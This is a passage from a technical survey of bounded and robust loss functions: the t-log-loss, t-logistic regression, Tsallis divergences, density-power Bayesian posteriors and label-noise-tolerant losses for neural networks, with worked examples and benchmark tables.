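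One could multiply the estimated parameter by t afterwards. Ferrari and Yang tried this on data from a correct model and found the results unpromising. By their variance formula, the rescaled estimate of an exponential rate has an efficiency of 78 percent at t = 0.75. The density power divergence, which corrects the estimating equation instead of the estimate, has an efficiency of 86 percent at the same α.

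They accepted a bias mainly to reduce variance in small samples that had no outliers. They simulated exponential data and estimated the probability of exceeding a threshold, when the true probability was 0.01. For each sample they chose the t that minimized an estimate of the mean squared error.

| Observations | Average t | Maximum likelihood, average | Maximum likelihood, standard deviation | Lq-likelihood, average | Lq-likelihood, standard deviation |
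|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.939 | 0.0135 | 0.0148 | 0.0095 | 0.0110 |
| 50 | 0.977 | 0.0114 | 0.0074 | 0.0101 | 0.0063 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.0101 | 0.0021 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |

With 15 observations, the mean squared error is about half that of maximum likelihood, partly because two biases offset each other. Overestimating the mean raises the estimated tail probability more than an equal underestimate lowers it, so maximum likelihood gives too high a value on average, and a t below 1 lowers the estimate. Confidence intervals from simulated samples are also a third shorter at about the same coverage, 93 percent. With 500 observations, the mean squared error is only about 4 percent lower than that of maximum likelihood.

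To remove the bias in large samples, t must approach 1 as the number of observations n grows. Ferrari and Yang prove that the estimate then converges to the true parameter, and that its error has the usual normal distribution around zero if and only if √n(t − 1) also goes to zero, as it does for t = 1 − 1/n. In their simulations, the estimate usually improved on maximum likelihood when t was between 1/n and 1/√n away from 1, in the correct direction.

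Whether t should be above or below 1 depends on what one wants to estimate. For the covariance matrix of a normal distribution, t should be slightly below 1. For the rate of an exponential distribution, it should be slightly above 1, which gives improbable observations more weight than maximum likelihood does. For the tail probability of the same exponential distribution, it should be below 1.

Such a schedule also removes most of the protection against outliers. With 100 observations and t = 0.99, an observation with a millionth of another's density still has 87 percent of the other's weight. With 1,000 observations and t = 0.999, it has 99 percent. A user who expects a constant share of bad data needs a fixed t and has to accept the bias or correct it.

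### t-logistic regression

Logistic regression computes an activation a_c for each class c and converts the activations into probabilities exp(a_c − G), where G makes them sum to one. In *t-logistic regression*, Ding and Vishwanathan (2010) replaced exp with exp_t, with t above 1, and kept the ordinary log-loss. G then has no closed form in general, so the computer has to find it numerically for each example.

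Suppose there are two classes and the activation of the wrong class is higher than that of the labelled class by m. In ordinary logistic regression, the log-loss is close to m when m is large. With t = 1.5, the probability of the labelled class is about (1 + m/2)^(−2), so the loss is about 2 log(1 + m/2). For m = 20 this is 4.8 instead of 20, and for m = 200 it is 9.2 instead of 200.

This loss has no upper limit, but its slope falls towards zero. As an input x moves farther into the wrong region, m grows in proportion to |x| and the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/|x|, so the point's influence on the coefficients levels off. That influence keeps growing like √|x| under Pregibon's method from the 1980s and returns to zero under the density power loss. The t-logistic loss is therefore unbounded but has bounded influence in this direction, the reverse of the regression example above.

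The price is a non-convex training problem, because the loss curves downward for badly misclassified points. Ding and Vishwanathan train the model by block coordinate descent, which adjusts one group of variables at a time. The loss has a structure that suits this method. If p is the probability of an example's label, then

−log p = log(p^(1−t))/(t − 1), where p^(1−t) = 1 + (t − 1)(G − a)

and a is the activation of the labelled class. The quantity p^(1−t) is a convex function of the coefficients, and only the logarithm around it spoils the convexity. One can therefore alternate between two steps:

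1. Give each example the weight p^(t−1), computed from the current model.
2. Hold the weights fixed and choose the coefficients that minimize the weighted sum of p^(1−t), which is a convex problem.

A logarithm never rises above its tangent, so no round can increase the total loss. Misclassified examples have small p and get small weights in the next round. The procedure can still stop at a local minimum, but Ding and Vishwanathan report that on synthetic and real data sets it tolerated wrong labels and depended little on the starting values, unlike other methods with non-convex losses.

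*Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* (Amid and Warmuth, 2017) combines both modifications in one formula, with a parameter t₁ for the logarithm and t₂ for the exponential. Each example's gradient then contains the factor p^(t₂−t₁). This factor is √p for both the t-log-loss with ordinary probabilities at t₁ = 0.5 and t-logistic regression at t₂ = 1.5, but p itself falls exponentially with the t-log-loss and like a power with t-logistic regression. Amid and Warmuth got their best results with t₁ below 1 and t₂ above 1, a combination that led to the bi-tempered loss for neural networks.

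### Tsallis divergence and t-divergence

Two divergences with similar names belong to this theory. The Tsallis divergence of a distribution p from a distribution r is

Σ r^t (log_t r − log_t p) = (1 − Σ r^t p^(1−t))/(1 − t)

At t = 0.5 it is twice the squared Hellinger distance that Beran used. Like that distance, it requires a density estimate when the data are continuous.

Ding and colleagues define the t-divergence with an escort distribution, which is a distribution raised to a power and rescaled to sum to one. They replace r^t in the Tsallis divergence with r^t/Σ r^t, which divides it by Σ r^t. If r is (0.9, 0.1) and p is (0.5, 0.5), the Tsallis divergence at t = 0.5 is 0.211 and the t-divergence is 0.167. When r is fixed, the divisor is constant, so the same p minimizes both.

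For ordinary exponential families, the negative of Shannon's entropy is the convex dual of G, the function that normalizes the probabilities, and many approximation methods are based on this duality. For t-exponential families, Tsallis's entropy lacks this property, but the t-entropy, which is Tsallis's entropy divided by the same sum, has it. The t-divergence is the Bregman divergence of the negative t-entropy, meaning the gap between this convex function and its tangent. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is likewise the Bregman divergence of the negative of Shannon's entropy.

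Ding and colleagues used the t-divergence to approximate complicated distributions by Student t-distributions. In a toy example, a classifier processed 4,000 points in 100 dimensions, one at a time, while the correct boundary changed completely every 400 points. It misclassified 34 percent of the points with a normal prior and 24 percent with a Student prior with three degrees of freedom. When each change affected only a tenth of the boundary's coefficients, the error rates were 15 and 13 percent. The test measured how quickly the classifier adapted, not how well it resisted outliers. In *Statistical machine learning in the t-exponential family of distributions*, Ding later combined the t-divergence with t-logistic regression to obtain a wider family of convex and non-convex losses.

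### Exaggerated probabilities

The bias of maximum Lq-likelihood has a simple counterpart for discrete outcomes. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the true probabilities and p₁, p₂ and so on the reported ones. The expected t-log-loss is

Σ rᵢ (1 − pᵢ^(1−t))/(1 − t)

Because the reported probabilities must sum to one, the derivative with respect to pᵢ, −rᵢ pᵢ^(−t), is the same for every outcome at the minimum. Hence pᵢ^t is proportional to rᵢ, and pᵢ to rᵢ^(1/t). The best report is the escort distribution of order 1/t, so the t-log-loss is not proper for any t between 0 and 1.

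If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the best report at t = 0.5 is proportional to their squares, 0.81 and 0.01, which gives 0.988 and 0.012. Its expected loss is 0.189, compared with 0.229 for reporting the true probabilities. At t = 0.9 the best report is much closer to the true probabilities, at 0.92 and 0.08. At t = 0 the best report is 1 for the more probable outcome and 0 for the other.

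Zecchin and colleagues, who use the t-log-loss to train ensembles of models, give the order of the escort distribution as t instead of 1/t. This must be wrong because, with t = 0.5, it would turn probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, making the rare outcome more prominent when the loss should make it less so. The slip is easy to make because the Tsallis divergence contains r^t. For the expected t-log-loss to match the Tsallis divergence from some distribution s, s^t must be proportional to r, so s is proportional to r^(1/t). Ferrari and Yang derive the order 1/t, as do Amid and Warmuth.

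Raising probabilities to a positive power does not change their order, so the most probable class stays the same. Amid and Warmuth use this to prove that their loss leads to the correct classification rule when the model is flexible enough and the data unlimited. The t-log-loss may therefore be adequate if only the predicted class matters, but the probabilities learned with it are overconfident.

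A user can reverse the distortion by raising the reported probabilities to the power t and rescaling them, but this also restores the outliers. Suppose the target probabilities of three outcomes are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and 5 percent of the data are errors that all show the third outcome. The three outcomes then have probabilities 0.855, 0.095 and 0.05 in the data. At t = 0.5 the best report is 0.984, 0.012 and 0.003. This report almost eliminates the errors, but it reduces the genuine second outcome from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Reversing the distortion returns the second outcome to 9.5 percent and the errors to 5 percent.

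### The term that restores properness

Adding (1/(1 + α)) Σ p^(1+α), where the sum covers all possible outcomes, turns the t-log-loss into the density power loss. To see this, multiply the sum of the two terms by 1 + α:

(1 + α) [(1 − p(x)^α)/α + (1/(1 + α)) Σ p^(1+α)] = Σ p^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) p(x)^α + (1 + α)/α

The first two terms on the right are the density power loss for a single observation x, and the last is a constant. For densities, an integral replaces the sum.

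The added term makes the loss proper, because the density power divergence is smallest when the model matches the true distribution. With true probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and α = 0.5, the expected values are:

| Reported probabilities | t-log-loss | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.341 | 0.516 | 0.858 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.590 | 0.819 |
| 0.988 and 0.012 | 0.189 | 0.655 | 0.844 |

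The added term is larger for more concentrated distributions, which offsets the advantage of exaggeration. For discrete outcomes the term never exceeds 1/(1 + α), so the total is still bounded, here by 2.67. At α = 1 the total is ½ plus the quadratic loss, ½ Σ (δᵢ − pᵢ)², where δᵢ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others.

Properness does not by itself protect against outliers. In the example with three outcomes, every proper loss, including the density power loss, has its minimum at 0.855, 0.095 and 0.05 if the model can represent those probabilities, which include the errors. The density power loss protects against outliers only when the model cannot fit them along with the rest of the data, as a Poisson distribution could not fit the fly with 91 mutant daughters. The t-log-loss can suppress rare errors even in a fully flexible model, but it then suppresses rare correct observations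 too.

### Proper or local

The added term contains the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur, so the density power loss is not local. No other smooth correction could avoid this, because only the log-loss is both proper and local when there are three or more outcomes. The proof of this result required p f′(p) to be the same for every p, where f is the local loss. For the t-log-loss, p f′(p) is −p^α, which is constant only at α = 0.

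The condition on the number of outcomes is necessary. With two outcomes, the probability of one determines that of the other, so p f′(p) need only have the same value at p and 1 − p. The loss (1 − p)² satisfies this, since p f′(p) is −2p(1 − p). It is local, proper and never above 1. With three outcomes, it is not proper. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, reporting 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03 minimizes the expected loss. The t-log-loss is not proper even with two outcomes, because p^α and (1 − p)^α differ unless p is one half.

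Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner (2019), in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, weaken the requirement by considering only calibrated reports. A distribution is calibrated if, for every probability c that it assigns, the outcomes assigned c have an average true probability of c. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the only calibrated reports are the truth and 0.5 for each outcome, so the exaggerated report of 0.988 and 0.012 is excluded.

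Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the true distribution has the lowest expected loss among calibrated distributions whenever the loss is a strictly concave function of 1/p. The t-log-loss meets this condition, since with z = 1/p it equals (1 − z^(−α))/α. This justifies using it to compare calibrated distributions, but not to train a model without constraints, because nothing then keeps the model calibrated and the t-log-loss pushes it away from calibration. Checking calibration exactly would also require knowing the true probabilities, although the paper extends its results to approximate calibration.

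Even among calibrated reports, the t-log-loss distinguishes good reports from bad ones less clearly when there are many possible outcomes. Haghtalab and colleagues give a lower bound on how much worse a wrong report must score than the truth. The bound depends only on the distance between the two distributions for the log-loss, but for the t-log-loss it also shrinks like N^(−α), where N is the number of outcomes. With 10,000 outcomes and a total absolute difference of 1 between the distributions, the bound is about 2.6 times smaller than for the log-loss at α = 0.1 and about 130 times smaller at α = 0.5. At α = 1, where the loss is 1 − p, they construct an example in which a calibrated but wrong report can beat the truth unless the sample size grows in proportion to N.

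The log-loss has a different weakness in small samples. A distribution that gives probability zero to one rare outcome has an infinite expected log-loss, but its average loss on a sample is finite if that outcome does not appear. A rare outcome can add only a little to the expected value of a bounded loss, so a sample of moderate size gives a reliable estimate of that value. Haghtalab and colleagues show that calibration removes the problem for the log-loss, because a calibrated distribution never gives an outcome less than 1/N of its true probability.

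They suggest log(log(1/p)) as a compromise. It has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that improbable observations matter much less than under the log-loss, and its guarantees weaken only with the logarithm of N. To illustrate, they fitted a simple model of letter sequences to English words with 12 percent French and German words mixed in. The model trained with the log-loss had an average log-loss of 11.25 and produced samples such as "brappost" and "hild". Another model had a higher log-loss, 12.26, but a slightly lower alternative loss, 2.18 instead of 2.22. Its samples included "the", "not" and "of", and it fitted the common English words better.

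## 2016 to 2023: Bayesian learning with bounded losses

Bayesian learning produces a probability distribution over the model's parameters, θ, instead of a single best estimate. It starts from a prior π(θ), which represents the analyst's beliefs before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior. The likelihood is e^(−L), where L is the total log-loss, so an outlier that dominates the log-loss also dominates the posterior.

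### Bayes' rule as a minimization problem

In 1988 Arnold Zellner showed that the posterior is also the solution of a minimization problem. Let q be any distribution over θ, and consider the sum

∫ q(θ) L(θ) dθ + D(q, π)

The first term is the average loss under q, which is lowest if q puts everything on the best-fitting parameters. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the prior, which is lowest if q ignores the data. The sum can be rewritten as

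∫ q(θ) log [q(θ) / (π(θ) e^(−L(θ)))] dθ

Up to a constant, this objective is the divergence of q from the distribution proportional to π(θ) e^(−L(θ)), so that distribution minimizes it. If L is the total log-loss, the minimizer is the ordinary posterior.

The derivation works for other losses too. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that the result is still a valid update of beliefs about the θ with the lowest expected loss. For example, with the loss |θ − x|, one can update beliefs about a median without any model of the data. They also prove that the distance from the prior must be the Kullback-Leibler divergence for the result to be the same whether the data arrive together or one at a time.

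### The density-power posterior

Abhik Ghosh and Ayanendranath Basu put the density power loss into this formula in 2016. As Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, write it, the posterior is proportional to

π(θ) exp( Σ [f(xᵢ)^α/α − ∫ f^(1+α) dx/(1 + α)] )

Suppose the prior for the ten-point sample gives probability 1/2 to a mean of 0 and 1/2 to a mean of 1. The total log-loss is 5 lower at 1 than at 0, so the ordinary posterior odds are e⁵, or 148 to 1, in favour of 1. With the density power loss at α = 0.25, the total is 3.4 lower at 0, and the posterior odds are 29 to 1 in favour of 0.

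Ghosh and Basu proved that their posterior approaches a normal distribution around the density power estimate as the sample grows. Robust Bayesian methods of this kind have since spread to applied fields such as product testing. For example, *Robust Bayesian approach for reliability prognosis of nondestructive one-shot devices* (2024) uses the same construction.

A bounded loss makes the prior matter more. In the normal example at α = 0.25, one observation can change the odds between two means by at most 24 to 1, however far apart they are. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but all the data lie at 10. Two observations are enough to make 10 more probable than 0 under the log-loss, compared with 16 under the density power loss. A flat prior over the whole line, common in ordinary Bayesian work, cannot be used because the loss levels off for distant means and the posterior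 would have infinite total probability.

### Choosing the divergence by purpose

Jewson, Smith and Holmes assume that every model is wrong to some degree. No parameter value is then the true one, so the analyst has to choose how to measure the fitted model's closeness to reality. Ordinary Bayesian updating implicitly uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, under which a good fit requires accurate tails. They argue that the choice should depend on the model's purpose, and that it is a subjective judgement like the choice of a prior.

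For making decisions, they recommend total variation distance, which is half the integral of |g − f|, where g is the true density and f is the model's. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the total variation distance between the model and the true distribution is at most ε, and utilities lie between 0 and 1, then the decision that is best under the model has an expected utility at most 2ε below the best achievable. The Kullback-Leibler divergence can be very large even when the total variation distance is tiny.

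In one of their examples, 99 percent of the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rest come from one with mean 5 and variance 25. The standard normal model is within 0.01 of this mixture in total variation. With unlimited data, however, minimizing the log-loss gives a normal model with variance 1.49, which is almost 0.1 away.

Total variation and the Hellinger distance require a density estimate, so Jewson and colleagues suggest the density power divergence when estimating the density is impractical. They keep the Kullback-Leibler divergence for small samples and for problems where the tails matter, such as setting betting odds.

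They tested several divergences on regressions with 200 observations, in which the noise was much larger at some input values than at others. With 20 input variables, the squared error summed over 100 test points was 25.9 for the ordinary posterior and 14.9 for the density-power posterior. With one input variable, the errors were 3.3 and 1.9. However, with 20 input variables the density-power posterior underestimated the noise variance, even though none of the observations was an error. The true variance, averaged over the input values, was 2.43. The ordinary posterior's estimate was 2.38, and the density-power posterior's was 1.27. The density-power model is therefore better at predicting the average response, but would understate the spread of future observations.

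Another test used a simple time-series model fitted to 1,000 observations with highly volatile errors. The root mean squared prediction error was 1.87 with the ordinary posterior and 1.07 with one based on the Hellinger distance. When the model was correct, the prediction errors were 0.49 and 0.48, respectively.

### Robust variational inference

Computing the exact posterior of a neural network requires an integral over all its weights, which is rarely feasible. Variational inference instead restricts q to a simple family, often an independent normal distribution for each weight, and searches that family for the distribution with the lowest sum of average loss and divergence from the prior. In *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences*, Futami, Sato and Sugiyama kept this procedure but replaced the log-loss with the density power loss or a loss derived from the γ-divergence.

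They also worked out the influence functions. Under the log-loss, a wrong output in a regression has unlimited influence. An extreme input does too if the network uses ReLU units, whose output grows with their input, but not if it uses tanh units, whose output levels off. Both robust losses keep the influence bounded in all these cases. On a classification task with ReLU units, flipping one training label changed the average test log-likelihood by 0.00165 under the log-loss and by 0.00003 under the density power loss with α = 0.1.

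The next table gives root mean squared test errors for three regression data sets with outliers added to both inputs and outputs. The parameters of the robust losses were chosen by cross-validation.

| Data set | Outliers | Log-loss, normal errors | Log-loss, Student t errors | Density power loss | γ-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0% | 8.87 | 7.34 | 7.58 | 7.34 |
| Concrete | 20% | 16.8 | 11.1 | 8.15 | 9.25 |
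| Power plant | 0% | 4.41 | 4.43 | 4.37 | 4.45 |
| Power plant | 20% | 9.97 | 4.56 | 4.41 | 4.53 |
| Protein | 0% | 5.61 | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.79 |
| Protein | 20% | 6.14 | 4.98 | 4.96 | 4.95 |

The robust losses cost almost nothing on clean data here and prevented most of the damage from outliers.

### Averaging several models

These methods address outliers but do little for a model that is too simple. Bayesian predictions average the densities of many models drawn from the posterior, and the average can have a shape that no single model has. The ordinary criterion does not account for this because it measures the average loss of the individual models, not the loss of their average.

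With data at 2 and −2 and normal models of variance 1, a posterior split equally between means of 2 and −2 predicts well, since the averaged density has a log-loss of 1.61 at either point. But the ordinary criterion averages the two models' separate log-losses, which gives 4.92. A single model with mean 0 has a log-loss of 2.92, so it scores better under that criterion.

In *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019), Masegosa proposed a criterion that accounts for the averaging over models. With a neural network on noisy sinusoidal data, it reached a test log-likelihood of up to −25.2, compared with −50.2 for ordinary variational inference. In 2020, Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon proposed a criterion based on the log-loss of an average of m models, but neither method protects against outliers.

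Zecchin and colleagues combined that average with the t-log-loss. Their (m, t)-robust method draws m parameter values θ₁, …, θₘ from q and uses the loss

−log_t [(p(x|θ₁) + … + p(x|θₘ))/m]

averaged over the possible draws. The training criterion is the mean of this loss over the data plus (m/β) D(q, π), where the constant β sets the weight of the data against the prior. With m = 1 and t = 1 it is the criterion for ordinary Bayesian learning.

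Raising the parameter m favors a posterior whose models cover different parts of the data, which helps when a single model is too simple. Lowering t helps with outliers by limiting the loss from observations to which the whole ensemble assigns low probability.

When m is greater than 1, the minimizer has no closed form, because the best probability for one model θ depends on which other models are likely to be drawn with it. In small problems, one can start with a guess for q and update it repeatedly. For neural networks, Zecchin and colleagues use variational inference.

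### What the criterion guarantees

With high probability over the choice of data, the ensemble's expected t-log-loss is at most the criterion plus a term that does not depend on q. Minimizing the criterion therefore minimizes an upper bound on the expected loss. This bound refers to contaminated data. If a share ε of the data are outliers and no model density exceeds C, the expected loss on clean data is at most

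(criterion + the same term)/(1 − ε) + ε(C^α − 1)/((1 − ε)α)

where α = 1 − t. Outliers can loosen this bound only to a limited extent, by up to εC^α/((1 − ε)α). For classification, where C = 1, this is 0.22 with 10 percent outliers and t = 0.5. Under the log-loss there is no such limit.

The guarantee does not carry over to the log-loss. Zecchin and colleagues construct a sequence of examples in which the lowest expected t-log-loss goes to zero while the log-loss grows without limit.

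The influence of an added point again depends on p^(−t) times the derivative of p, where p is now the ensemble's averaged density at that point. Suppose the models are normal with variance 1 and the posterior for their mean is also normal with variance 1. With t = 0.5, p^(−t) is 169 at a point 6 units from the centre, compared with 1.9 at the centre. But the derivative of p at the distant point is only 0.0001, so the product is 0.018. Under the log-loss, the product at the same point is 3, and it keeps growing with distance.

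### Two humps and an outlier

The main example uses the earlier two-humped target, in which each hump has variance 2, and the same normal models with variance 1. The data set has only five points, including an outlier from a distribution centred on −8. The table shows the total variation distance between the prediction and the target.

| Models averaged | t = 1 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.7 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.3 |
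|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| m = 10 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Ordinary Bayesian learning (top left) is 0.59 from the target. Averaging ten models reduces the distance to 0.35, and also lowering t to 0.5 reduces it to 0.19. But m = 1 does just as well at t = 0.5 (first row), so in this example the bounded loss alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

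A likely reason is that a bounded loss leaves the posterior wide. At t = 0.5, with the data at their usual weight, each observation can change the odds between two means by a factor of at most 3.5, so five observations cannot concentrate the posterior on one narrow curve, and the prediction covers both humps regardless of m. With more data this effect would fade, and m should matter more.

Choosing the t-log-loss over the density power loss also matters here, because an average of these normal models can reproduce the outliers under any proper loss. If 10 percent of the data are outliers, the escort distribution at t = 0.5 gives them less than 3 percent, but it also reduces the smaller hump from 30 percent to less than 20 percent.

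A regression example shows a smaller benefit. The target has two branches, and 10 percent of the training data are outliers that lie between them. With m = 20 and the log-loss, these outliers raised the total variation distance by 56 percent. Lowering t to 0.8 removed slightly less than half of that increase.

### Images with wrong labels and house prices

Zecchin and colleagues also trained small neural networks on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten letters and digits (Extended MNIST), and colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They changed 30 percent of the training labels at random and tested on clean data. With ten models and a well-chosen t, their method was more accurate than the version with m = 1 and than deep ensembles, which average separately trained networks. A suitable t below 1 also gave higher accuracy than the log-loss.

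Calibration also improved. The expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, was much lower with t below 1 than for deep ensembles. On the digits, predictions were underconfident with the log-loss, well calibrated with t = 0.5 and ten models, and overconfident when t was too low.

This pattern arises because the t-log-loss tends to exaggerate probabilities. If 30 percent of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits, a model that matches the training data gives a clear image of a 7 only a 70 percent probability of being a 7. At t = 0.5, the model minimizes its expected loss by reporting 98 percent, which is closer to the truth for clean test images. On clean training data, the same loss would turn a real 60 to 40 uncertainty into 69 to 31. The improvement in calibration therefore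 depends on matching t to the amount of label noise.

In a radio-signal test with interference in 30 percent of the training samples, Zecchin found that lowering t improved calibration and averaging four models improved accuracy. These separate effects matched the theory more closely.

The other large test was to predict Californian house prices, with up to 30 percent of the training prices replaced by random values. With clean training data, t = 1 gave the lowest log-loss on clean test data, so a bounded loss only made the predictions worse. Averaging five models still helped. With outliers, a suitable t below 1 kept the test loss close to its clean-data level. Zecchin and colleagues write that the best t increased with the share of outliers, which is surprising because a higher t gives less protection.

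For cases where the prior is badly chosen, they add the option of replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior with a Rényi divergence, a related measure with an adjustable parameter. When they centred the prior for the network's weights on 1 instead of 0, using the Rényi divergence reduced the harm, especially with ten models. However, it follows from Bissiri and colleagues' proof that the result can depend on the order in which the data arrive when this divergence is used.

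### How much weight should the data get?

Doubling a loss L does not change the estimate that minimizes it, but it narrows a generalized posterior as if every observation had occurred twice. The log-loss has a natural scale because e^(−L) is a probability when L is the log-loss. Other losses lack such a scale, so the analyst must choose a weight w for the data and use wL in place of L.

Jewson and colleagues reply that the problem does not arise for divergences in their standard form, so they set w = 1. But a divergence can have more than one standard form. The density power loss in *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences* is 1 + α times the one Jewson and colleagues use, which reduces the posterior variance by a fifth when α = 0.25.

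The unit of measurement also affects interval coverage. Suppose lengths follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and we estimate the mean from a large clean sample with α = 0.25 and w = 1. The density power estimate is the same in any unit, but switching from centimetres to metres multiplies the density by 100 and the loss by 100^0.25, or 3.2. As a result, a nominal 95 percent interval contains the true mean 99 percent of the time in centimetres and 84 percent of the time in metres.

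Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to choose w and do not recommend one over the others. One is to match the posterior's intervals to ordinary confidence intervals, which gives w = 1.65 when the data are in centimetres. Another is to decide how many observations the prior should count as, and a third is to treat w as unknown and give it its own prior. Classification avoids the unit problem because probabilities have no units, but w must still be chosen.

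### A posterior without a model

An ordinary posterior gives the probability of each θ, assuming the data came from the model. A generalized posterior cannot be interpreted this way. For a normal model, e^(−loss) levels off at a positive value as x moves away from the mean, so its integral over x is infinite and it cannot be rescaled into a probability density. Ghosh and Basu called their result a "pseudo-posterior" partly for this reason, and later justified it as the ordinary posterior of an altered model. Jewson and colleagues object that the altered model does not describe anyone's beliefs.

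Their defence is that the ordinary reading of a posterior also fails when the model is wrong, because no θ produced the data. A posterior can then only express a belief about the θ that brings the model closest to reality, and the density-power posterior does this for a different measure of closeness. This defence is fair if the analyst can explain why that measure suits the purpose, but it does not determine the weight w, on which every probability in the posterior depends. It is also harder to apply when m is above 1, because the loss is then defined for a set of models instead of a single θ.

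### Modelling the outliers instead

The alternative is to keep Bayes' rule and the log-loss and include the outliers in the model. One can replace the normal distribution with a Student t-distribution or with a mixture, such as 0.9 times a normal distribution for good data plus 0.1 times a very wide one for errors. Unlike a bounded loss, which yields only weights, the mixture gives each observation a probability of being an error. For the ten-point sample, with a standard deviation of 10 for the errors and a mean of 0 for both parts, this probability is practically 1 for the observation at 10 and about 1 percent for each zero.

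In the corresponding model for two-class labels, each label is wrong with probability ε. The probability of the observed label is then ε + (1 − 2ε)p, where p is the network's probability for that label. This never falls below ε, so the log-loss never exceeds −log ε, or 2.3 at ε = 0.1. Modeling the label errors explicitly can therefore bound the loss by itself, and p is still the network's prediction for the clean label.

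The experiments by Futami and colleagues include both rivals. In the regression table, Student t errors do almost as well as the robust losses on two of the three data sets and clearly worse on the concrete data with outliers. In classification, the results with 20 percent outliers were:

| Data set | Log-loss | Label-error model | Density power loss | γ-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 60.6% | 89.8% | 92.2% | 91.6% |
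| EEG | 56.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 72.2% |
| Forest cover | 56.4% | 71.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% |

These are test accuracies, and several vary by six or more percentage points between runs. The label-error model beats the density power loss on two of the three data sets, and the γ-divergence beats the label-error model at least slightly on all three. However, the outliers included corrupted inputs as well as wrong labels, and the label-error model accounts only for wrong labels.

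Jewson and colleagues give a more general reason to prefer a robust loss. With a heavy-tailed model, the analyst has to mix a description of the process with a precaution against errors, and the model's predictions then include the heavy tails. A robust loss separates the precaution from the description. It still assumes that errors are improbable under the model, but the analyst does not have to specify their distribution.

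## 2018 to 2026: neural networks trained on wrong labels and outliers

For an image classifier, an outlier is usually a picture with the wrong label. Most of the theory deals with uniform label noise, in which a randomly chosen share η of the labels are wrong and every wrong class is equally likely. Researchers began to train neural networks with bounded losses because of two results on label noise, from 2008 and 2017.

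### Convex losses and label noise

Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted sum of simple rules. Many versions choose the weights by minimizing a convex function of the activations, such as the log-loss. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (2008), Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that for every noise rate between 0 and 50 percent, there is a data set that such a method classifies perfectly when trained on correct labels, but no better than guessing when that fraction of the labels is flipped at random.

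Their construction needs only four examples with two input values each: one at (1, 0), two at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ), where γ is small. All four belong to the positive class, so the sign of the first value classifies them correctly. If γ is 0.02 and 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the weighted sum with the lowest log-loss has weights of about 2.5 and 9.3. It gives the two examples at (0.02, −0.02) an activation of −0.14, so it misclassifies half the data.

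The wrong labels at (1, 0) cause the problem by keeping the first weight near 2.2, which gives the other three examples activations of only about 0.04. Raising the second weight helps the example at (0.02, 0.1) five times as much as it harms each of the two at (0.02, −0.02), so training raises that weight.

This failure occurs only when the model is simple. With ten classes and 40 percent uniform noise, the right label still has probability 0.6 and each wrong one 0.044, so a fully flexible model with unlimited data would pick the right class even under the log-loss. With finite data, however, neural networks can memorize individual wrong labels. *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences* (Amid, Warmuth and colleagues, 2019) reports this on handwritten digits. Test accuracy was high early in training and fell as the networks learned the wrong labels. The drop came earlier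 and was more severe with the log-loss than with a bounded loss.

### Losses that tolerate uniform noise

Aritra Ghosh, Himanshu Kumar and P. S. Sastry gave a simple condition for tolerance in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Call a loss symmetric if its values for all K possible labels always add up to the same constant C, whatever the network predicts. If an example's loss with the right label is L, its expected loss under uniform noise is

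(1 − η)L + η(C − L)/(K − 1) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))L + ηC/(K − 1)

The last term does not depend on the network, and the factor in front of L is positive when η is below 1 − 1/K. The same network then minimizes the expected loss with and without noise. For ten classes, this holds when less than 90 percent of the labels are wrong.

The loss equal to one minus the probability of the label is symmetric, because its values over the K possible labels add up to K − 1. It is the t-log-loss with α = 1, and machine-learning papers often call it the mean absolute error. It also solves Long and Servedio's example. The log-loss is not symmetric, because its sum over the labels has no upper limit.

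For α between 0 and 1, the t-log-loss is only approximately symmetric. Its sum over the labels varies by at most (K^(1−α) − 1)/α, so noise can raise the clean expected loss of the best network by at most

η(K^(1−α) − 1)/(α(K − 1 − Kη))

With ten classes and 40 percent noise, this is 0.11 at α = 0.7, where the maximum loss is 1.43, and 5.6 at α = 0.1, where the maximum loss is 10.

Talak and colleagues object, fairly, that such theorems assume a particular kind of noise and unlimited data. By the same definition, squared error in regression tolerates any amount of noise with mean zero, although a single outlier can ruin the fit to a finite sample. Real labeling errors are also rarely uniform, because annotators confuse similar classes. For noise that depends on the class, the 2017 paper also assumes that some network has zero expected loss on clean data.

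### Generalized cross-entropy

The loss 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the label, trains poorly on difficult data sets. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018), Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu therefore proposed the loss (1 − p^q)/q as a compromise between 1 − p and the log-loss. It is the t-log-loss with α = q.

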